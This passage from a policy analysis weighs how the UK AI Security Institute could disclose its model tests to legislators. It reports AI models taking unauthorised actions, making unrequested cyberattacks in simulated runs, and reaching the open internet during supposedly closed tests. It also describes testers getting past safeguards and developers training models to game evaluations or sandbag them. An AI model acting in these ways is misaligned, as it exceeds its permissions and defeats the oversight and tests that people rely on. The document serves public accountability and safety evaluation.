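Publishing scores for hacking ability is easier to defend, and AISI released more of them on 1 December 2026. It had told models to get the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section of Zero Energy, its simulation of a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

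An attacker could learn from this that AI is cheap and worth trying. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal using the commercial version would still have to get past.

Defenders learned more. In a post alongside AISI's report, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the newest models might be able to break into some British companies' networks without human help. He expected open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027. He advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

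Haigh admitted that his advice on defences was not new. "What is new is the urgency", he wrote, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC could have given the same advice if AISI had kept its results secret, but companies would have had less reason to act on it quickly.

### Exposing trade secrets

AISI's 2024 policy also excluded proprietary information. A developer may give AISI an unreleased model, a description of its planned safeguards and the results of its own tests. A rival would gain from knowing when the model would be released, what it could do and how the developer planned to protect it.

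Raw transcripts can also be valuable because they sometimes contain a model's written reasoning. Rivals could use that reasoning to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. METR's cuts to its GPT-5 report included some reasoning extracts.

A lot of money can also be at stake before a launch. In September 2026 Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika. A leaked score for an unreleased model could have affected what investors would pay. That risk is a good reason for an institute to say nothing until the developer has announced the model.

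The argument for secrecy is much weaker after a model's release. AISI does not learn how the leading models were trained, so it cannot reveal the secrets rivals most want. Its own staff produce its scores. A bad score may reduce a developer's sales, but it does not reveal trade secrets, just as a bad hygiene rating can drive away a restaurant's customers without revealing its recipes. Developers publish similar scores in their system cards, often next to those of their rivals.

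British law lets officials consider lost sales as well as trade secrets when they answer a freedom of information request. But a company's wish to avoid bad publicity is a poor reason to keep legislators from learning how a product already on sale performed in a government test.

The trade-secrets argument hardly ever justifies hiding the fact that a test took place. The exception is when disclosing the test would reveal the existence of a secret model, but the question Narayan refused to answer in January was about companies' latest models, which were presumably already public. In July he answered most of it for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no sign that this harmed any of them, so his January refusal looks unnecessary.

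### Training to pass the test

According to Buckley, AISI also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. If AISI sent the same 100 dangerous requests to every new model, a developer that obtained the list could train its model to refuse all of them. The model might still answer reworded versions, but AISI would give it a perfect score, and ministers would believe it was much safer than it was.

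A developer could cheat on tests of ability in the opposite way. It might want a low score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, because a high one could alarm the government. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to get those wrong and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

Private tests are probably worth having, because there is a real danger that developers train their models on public ones, though nobody has shown how large that danger is. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, using some nonpublic tests, the model trailed American ones by six months more than DeepSeek's own figures suggested. That does not prove that DeepSeek trained the model on the public tests, because CAISI's tests and DeepSeek's may have measured different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant signs of such training among leading developers.

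However, developers can only train on a test's questions and answers, so AISI can publish a score without revealing them, just as exam boards publish results without revealing next year's paper.

AISI can also describe a test in some detail without making it useless. For Zero Energy, it disclosed how the network was divided, its main protections, where the models started and what they had to obtain. A developer could use this to prepare for that kind of test but would still have to work out how to break in.

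The details also helped readers judge the result. AISI disclosed that it had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections and that no human defenders were watching the network. It had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start. An MP who knew only that two models had succeeded every time would have overestimated what the test proved about real companies.

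Tests also go out of date. AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI can still use it on weaker models, including open-weight ones, so it has reason to keep the remaining details private for now. That reason will no longer apply once those models can solve it too, although AISI might still worry that someone would use the test's network to train a hacking model.

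Developers may also see the questions even if AISI never publishes them. If AISI tests a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record everything AISI sends. The testing agreements may forbid this, but legislators cannot check because the terms are unpublished. An MP who hears that the questions must stay secret could reasonably ask whether the developers have already seen them.

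According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's public testing software. AISI can evidently share its tools widely and still keep its most sensitive questions private.

### Losing access to the models

AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Fear of losing that goodwill probably explains some of officials' caution, though they rarely say so openly. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that "trusted relationships" enabled it to test a range of models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Outside evaluators have the same worry. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack admitted that it had affected some of their drafting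 and redactions.

Publishing test results could discourage companies from cooperating, because they would risk an embarrassing report when refusing would bring only a complaint. If enough companies refused, neither ministers nor the public would get results. Some people see this as a reason to change the law instead. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

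Fear of losing access can also justify more secrecy than the other reasons, because almost any unwelcome disclosure could offend a company, even an overall conclusion that contains no secrets. Officials who accepted this argument without limits would never publish anything a developer disliked, so it matters whether companies actually withdraw access after bad publicity.

### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos 5.1?

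Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the model had relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved members of Project Glasswing, an industry group formed around the original Mythos.

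The timing gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was reacting to bad publicity. Four weeks earlier, AISI had published its unflattering incident report on Mythos 5. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Anthropic had also limited that model to selected American organisations after a government review, yet AISI could still test it. AISI's report is one possible explanation for the change by September.

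But Anthropic left out other foreign bodies besides AISI. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1. De Zoete told the committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic could have punished AISI without excluding every other foreign organisation.

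Anthropic also published embarrassing information itself in the week of the FT's report, when it released a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests. It could still have resented AISI's account, but it was not trying to keep the whole subject quiet.

The American government was already controlling who could use Anthropic's models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company on 12 June, and two weeks later allowed it to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the latest AI, so British officials were worried before Mythos 5.1 came out.

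On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. An official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, which could explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. According to Minval Politika's summary of the FT's reporting, some British officials had suspected an American request when Anthropic first withheld the model, but they could not confirm it.

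LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. That is likely, but nobody has published the date of the request, and Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in early September. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra first, or may not yet have applied the policy to OpenAI.

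Anthropic had strong reasons to do what Washington wanted. The June controls had taken its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, and it was about to sell shares. According to Stan, Anthropic said at the launch of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners". If annoyance with AISI had been its only reason for withholding access, it would not have needed the government's help to extend it.

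American policy is therefore a much better explanation than AISI's report. The report may have made Anthropic less willing to argue on AISI's behalf, but there is no direct evidence of that.

American officials may also have been reluctant to let a foreign institute publish findings about American models. In June they had told CAISI to stop publishing its own findings on frontier models. The Russian newspaper Kommersant noted that a rule putting American testers first also affects who controls the results. But the senior official who spoke to Politico gave other reasons, that the companies were American and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

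Outside commentators offered other explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Neither blamed AISI's reports about particular models in the comments that The Next Web reported.

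### Access after critical reports

The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

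On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

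The word "retain" was carefully chosen. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have lasted longer, since AISI had by then been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. Narayan did not say whether AISI now had that model.

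AISI did not become noticeably more cautious while its access was in doubt. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks nobody had asked for. On 23 October it published an explanation of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. If the fear of losing access were well founded, these reports might have led OpenAI and Anthropic to end their relationships with AISI.

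| Date | What AISI published | What happened to its access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Its testers, like CAISI's, routinely got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic gave it later models, including Mythos Preview |
| 4 August 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of 19 unauthorised actions | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the Telegraph reported renewed access in October |
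| 4 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two | OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra before release |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs | AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off |

OpenAI's case is the clearest. AISI criticised its models twice in two months, but by December had still been able to test a newer one with the safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot switch them off, so OpenAI must have cooperated. Inc. Russia reported that the directors' letter to the prime minister on 29 November drew on data Anthropic had shared, so Anthropic had not cut AISI off completely either.

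These cases are few and involve only two companies. Google DeepMind has kept working with AISI, but AISI does not appear to have published a report naming a Gemini model, so nobody knows how Google would react to an unflattering one. Hacking scores are also a weak test of whether a company would tolerate unflattering reports, because they show that its model is powerful as well as dangerous.

The cases also include only what AISI chose to publish. It may have kept its most damaging findings private because it feared the developers' reaction. If so, its continued access shows only that companies will tolerate the criticism it has published so far.

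Still, the events of 2026 do not support the claim that AISI keeps getting models because of its secrecy. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 while Washington was restricting foreign access to its models, and AISI could have lost access even if it had published nothing all summer. American officials ended the dispute, and no one has reported that they asked AISI to publish less.

The next evidence may come from Zero Energy. AISI plans further tests with other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post. Publishing those results by name would show whether Google and Anthropic are as tolerant of being named as OpenAI has been.

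## How could lawmakers see more without exposing secrets?

The institutes have a lasting reason to keep their exact test questions, attack methods and raw transcripts secret. Legislators rarely need that material, but they do need to know which models the institutes tested, what the testers concluded and how the companies responded. Governments could give them this information in several ways, some of which need no new law.

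### A public register of tests

AISI could start by publishing a list of its tests. When a test ended, staff would enter the developer, the model, the dates, the areas covered and the kind of access AISI had. If the company had not yet announced the model, they would publish only the code name that AISI already gives each test, and replace it with the real name on launch day. They would link to the report or explain why there was none. The list could also name any developer that had refused to provide a model.

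Such entries would avoid the worries about attackers, trade secrets and training to the test. But a company might resent having its refusal published. Ministers seem worried about this, since in January 2026 they would not tell Parliament which companies had given AISI early access.

A register would let MPs work out how much they had not seen. Narayan told them that AISI had tested more than 30 models, but they had no list to compare with the published reports. Registers serve a similar purpose in medicine. Since 2005, the leading journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it by the time the first patient enrolled, so anyone can look for trials that never led to a paper.

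Nobody in government has proposed a register of AISI's tests, but an EU law and a draft British bill offer partial examples. The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. The campaign group ControlAI has drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would make British ministers publish a register of the main suppliers of computing power and review it at least once a year. The bill's purpose is to ban AI that could overpower the state, but MPs who reject the ban could still borrow the idea of a register.

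A company could use its entry as an endorsement, much as Google mentioned AISI's early access to Gemini 3 without disclosing what AISI found. Listing the areas tested would reduce that risk, because a reader could see, for example, that AISI had checked a model's hacking skills but not its safeguards.

### A short conclusion with a confidential annex

AISI could also write a public document of a page or two about each model, and a separate annex for ministers and selected legislators with the methods and dangerous details. The developer would get drafts of both and have, say, two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets. AISI would decide which objections to accept, and publish the conclusion once the model was on sale.

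An invented conclusion might read: "We tested this model for ten days with reduced safeguards. It completed a simulated attack on a company network. Our testers got past the public version's safeguards within a day. The developer has fixed two of the three flaws we reported." An MP could question a company for an hour using those four sentences, from which a criminal would learn almost nothing.

The annex would address the worries about attackers, trade secrets and training to the test, but it would do less for a company that disliked the conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues, who study independent evaluators, want a similar public statement for every evaluation. AISI's directors have shown in their letter to Burnham that they can describe an alarming subject briefly and publicly, though they wrote about the whole industry.

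The arrangement depends on who decides what goes into the annex. On 30 November, Liam Byrne complained to Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly and that some people in the industry also thought intervention was needed.

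In another example that month, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its internal models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. But OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information from it for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company that can decide what an assessor sees has less need to censor the report. AISI's conclusions would not be worth much unless it controlled both its access and the annex.

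### How medicine regulators do it

The European Medicines Agency has published reports on new medicines for decades. A company that wants to sell a medicine submits its trial results and manufacturing details, and the agency's experts assess them and recommend whether to allow the sale. The agency then removes commercially confidential information and publishes its report, which is often more than 100 pages long. Britain's medicines regulator publishes similar reports.

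Readers can see how the company ran its trials, how well the medicine worked, what side effects patients had and why the experts reached their view. Experts who disagreed can attach their reasons. The agency also publishes information about medicines it turned down and applications that companies withdrew, so there is a public record of failures. It mostly withholds details of how the company makes the medicine.

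Companies have challenged this openness and lost. PTC Therapeutics argued that the agency should presume a whole clinical study report confidential, but the EU's Court of Justice disagreed in January 2020. A company therefore has to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. AISI could adopt the same rule without waiting for legislation, if its agreements with developers allow it.

AI testing differs from medicine regulation in three ways that weaken the comparison. A drug company must submit its evidence before it can sell a medicine, whereas an AI developer can refuse testing by AISI and launch its model anyway. Medicine regulators also have long-established methods for judging whether a trial succeeded, while AISI thinks its science is too new to certify a model as safe. And a medicine stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a model's safeguards overnight,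 so a report on the model could be out of date within a week.

In one respect, though, AISI has a better case for openness than the medicines agency. AISI's staff produce their own scores, whereas the agency's reports rely largely on data that the companies paid for and own.

### Briefing a committee that can keep secrets

The Intelligence and Security Committee could read the annexes if the committee and the prime minister added AISI to the memorandum that defines the committee's remit. Parliament would not need to pass a new law.

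AISI's directors could then brief members in private on test results for named models. The committee would write a report and send it to the prime minister, who could remove passages that would damage the work of the agencies or other bodies the committee oversees. The public version would mark each cut with three asterisks, and the committee would have to state that the report had cuts.

This is how the committee already handles MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The American intelligence committees work similarly. In 2014 the Senate committee published about 500 pages on the CIA's torture of prisoners and kept the full report of more than 6,700 pages classified. The published part was damning, which shows that a committee can keep most of a report secret and still tell the public something important. But senators and officials argued about redactions for eight months before those pages came out.

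British lawmakers have also had to wait. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, partly because Parliament had to appoint a new committee after an election. With a similar delay, a report on an AI model would probably describe a product the developer had already replaced.

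Of the options that give legislators the detail, closed briefings would best address the worries about attackers and training to the test. They would also protect trade secrets, if members kept them confidential. But members could not tell other MPs what they had learned. If they discovered that one company's safeguards were far worse than its rivals', they could press ministers in private, but the business committee, which is drafting ideas for AI law, might invite the same company to a public hearing without knowing to ask about its safeguards.

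Intelligence oversight is also designed for secrets that belong to the state. Unlike MI5, which can't stop carrying out operations because it dislikes its overseers, a developer can stop sending models to AISI. If the prime minister may cut anything from the committee's reports that would damage AISI's work, a minister could argue that offending a developer would do so, making it hard for the committee to publish criticism of a named company.

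### Publishing by a deadline

Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, and gives the maker 90 days to fix each one. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the company does nothing, the team publishes when the 90 days are up. Since 2025, the team has also publicly named the company and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw.

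AISI could use the same deadlines. If it reported a weak safeguard to a developer on 1 March and the developer fixed it by 1 April, AISI would publish its finding on 1 May. If the developer ignored the warning, AISI would publish on 30 May. The developer could dispute the wording but not delay the report indefinitely.

The deadline would have to allow earlier publication, because AISI often publishes sooner. It released its findings on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after the launch began. For findings about hacking, a delay of more than a few months would also add little protection, since AISI found that open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones in four to seven months.

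A company can patch most software flaws, but some weaknesses in a model's safeguards may be permanent. A delay would therefore make it safe to publish scores and conclusions, but never a working recipe for anthrax or the prompts that produced it. A deadline for publication would also only postpone the embarrassment a company fears, and AISI would need to write the deadline into its testing agreements before receiving the model.

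### A legal right to the model

None of these options works for a model that AISI does not have. In its November 2026 report, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked ministers to fill that gap with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. Three of the committee's recommendations would produce more evidence about unreleased models.

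- On access, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access".
- On verification, developers would have to substantiate their safety claims, and the regulator could order an independent check.
- On evidence before release, a high-risk system would need a safety assessment that outsiders had scrutinised. A significant change to its abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new one.

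The regulator could also pause risky training, delay or ban a release and suspend a service. At present AISI can only tell a developer about a dangerous flaw and hope the developer fixes it. The regulator could act on the same finding, and MPs could then ask why it had or had not.

The government has not formally responded, and by convention it has until mid-January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when he set out principles that included openness about risks and checks by independent experts, possibly working inside the companies. Byrne thought these echoed the committee's report. But 10 Downing Street described AISI's evaluations as an offer of support to the companies, so the principles did not commit the government to compulsory access. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in the summer the government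 defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation.

Any law would have to define what must be tested. eWEEK points out that a requirement might cover only the underlying model, or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The difference matters because the unauthorised actions in AISI's own July incident came from agents with open internet access. A badly drafted law could let a developer submit only the model and leave out the tools and access that make it dangerous.

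A right of access would not by itself give Parliament any information. MPs would need another clause requiring the regulator to report to them, say every six months, on the models it had examined, the requests companies had refused and the warnings companies had not acted on. Under ControlAI's bill, for example, a minister would have to lay before Parliament a statement of the threats and the evidence before making rules about dangerous AI skills, then review the statement at least every six months. From 2027, California's emergency services office must send the state legislature a yearly anonymised summary of serious AI safety incidents, though this will not cover test results.

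American proposals for compulsory testing would mostly send the evidence to the executive branch. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Security Agency up to 60 days with a covered model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would publish reports on new models, and registered evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither account lists Congress as a recipient.

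Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had "meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do, and asked for mandatory independent audits. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes some signs of broad bipartisan support for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, which matters because President Trump could veto a bill with less support.

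British law also has limited reach. It could probably bind a company that sells a model in Britain, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law tied to the British market might not have covered it. A company facing both a British order and a conflicting American request would probably follow the American one. Byrne's committee seems aware of this, because it wants ministers to include cooperation on model access in their plans for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

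### Would AISI lose the developers' trust?

Developers give AISI models with the safeguards removed, and talk to its staff about flaws, partly because AISI cannot punish them. If it could fine a company or block a launch, the company might bring lawyers to every conversation and share only what the law required. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and civil society, made this argument when Labour was first planning an AI bill. It recommended that Parliament pass a law making AISI an independent technical body, but warned that regulatory powers would undermine AISI's position of trust.

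The paper also suggested giving AISI a legal mandate to share relevant information with regulators and the public, for defined purposes and with respect for trade secrets. The proposal did not include Parliament, though MPs could easily add it. As a warning about leaving such things for later, the paper cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British body that was meant to become independent and never did.

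ControlAI, by contrast, proposes turning AISI into the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards, and says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. The Tony Blair Institute's paper supported making AISI a statutory body but opposed giving it regulatory power. A speaker in a December 2025 Commons debate asked for a stronger statutory remit for AISI alongside independent oversight, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

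The committee's plan for a separate regulator falls between these positions. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports that a research group has also called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI should preserve some of developers' goodwill toward AISI, but perhaps less than supporters hope, because a developer whose product is banned on AISI's evidence will know where that evidence came from.

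Trust would still be useful under a compulsory system, because a law can more easily require a company to hand over a model than make its engineers explain how the model works. But the voluntary system had already failed to get AISI access to one major model in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with what AISI published. The fear of losing trust is a good reason to keep AISI's scientists apart from the people who issue fines, but a much weaker reason to have no regulator.

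Outside evaluators could do some of the testing if someone other than the developer vouched for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes that an independent body accredit and fund evaluators.

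### Europe's legal access, and the secrecy that came with it

The European Union already has many of the powers that the Commons committee wants. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

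Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies the law to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Because the rule covers whatever officials obtain in carrying out their tasks, the Commission could argue that it includes the scores from its own tests. British officials would find that harder to argue under their exemption for information received in confidence.

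Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a full report on a model's risks around the time they release it. They promise to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Members of the public can request Commission documents, but officials can refuse to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless a stronger public interest favours release.

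The European Parliament gets periodic reports on how the Act is working, and a separate agreement lets its members see some confidential Commission papers under controlled conditions. The Act doesn't give them a right to see the test results for a particular model. Although EU officials can demand to see much more than AISI can, a member of the European Parliament may know no more than a British MP.

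Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify. The new body that the Commons committee wants probably could qualify. That would give ministers a second source of evidence if the US government cut off the first.

The table sets out what each option would give to each audience.

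| Option | The public | Most MPs and members of Congress | A committee cleared to read secrets | Ministers and any regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Which models, when and in what areas, but no results | The same, and a list of missing reports to ask about | The same | Little that is new |
| Short conclusion with annex | The overall result for a named model | The same | The annex as well | The annex as well |
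| Closed briefings | A redacted report, months later | The same as the public | Detailed results, if ministers agree | Little that is new |
| Publication by a deadline | Scores for a named model within about three months | The same | Scores earlier, if AISI briefs it | Scores at once |
| Legal access, with confidentiality as in the EU | Very little | Very little, unless officials choose to share it | Nothing automatic | Models and evidence that companies can now refuse |
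| Legal access, with a duty to report to the legislature | A published report without dangerous detail | The same, and a regulator to question about it | The confidential part | Everything the regulator obtains |
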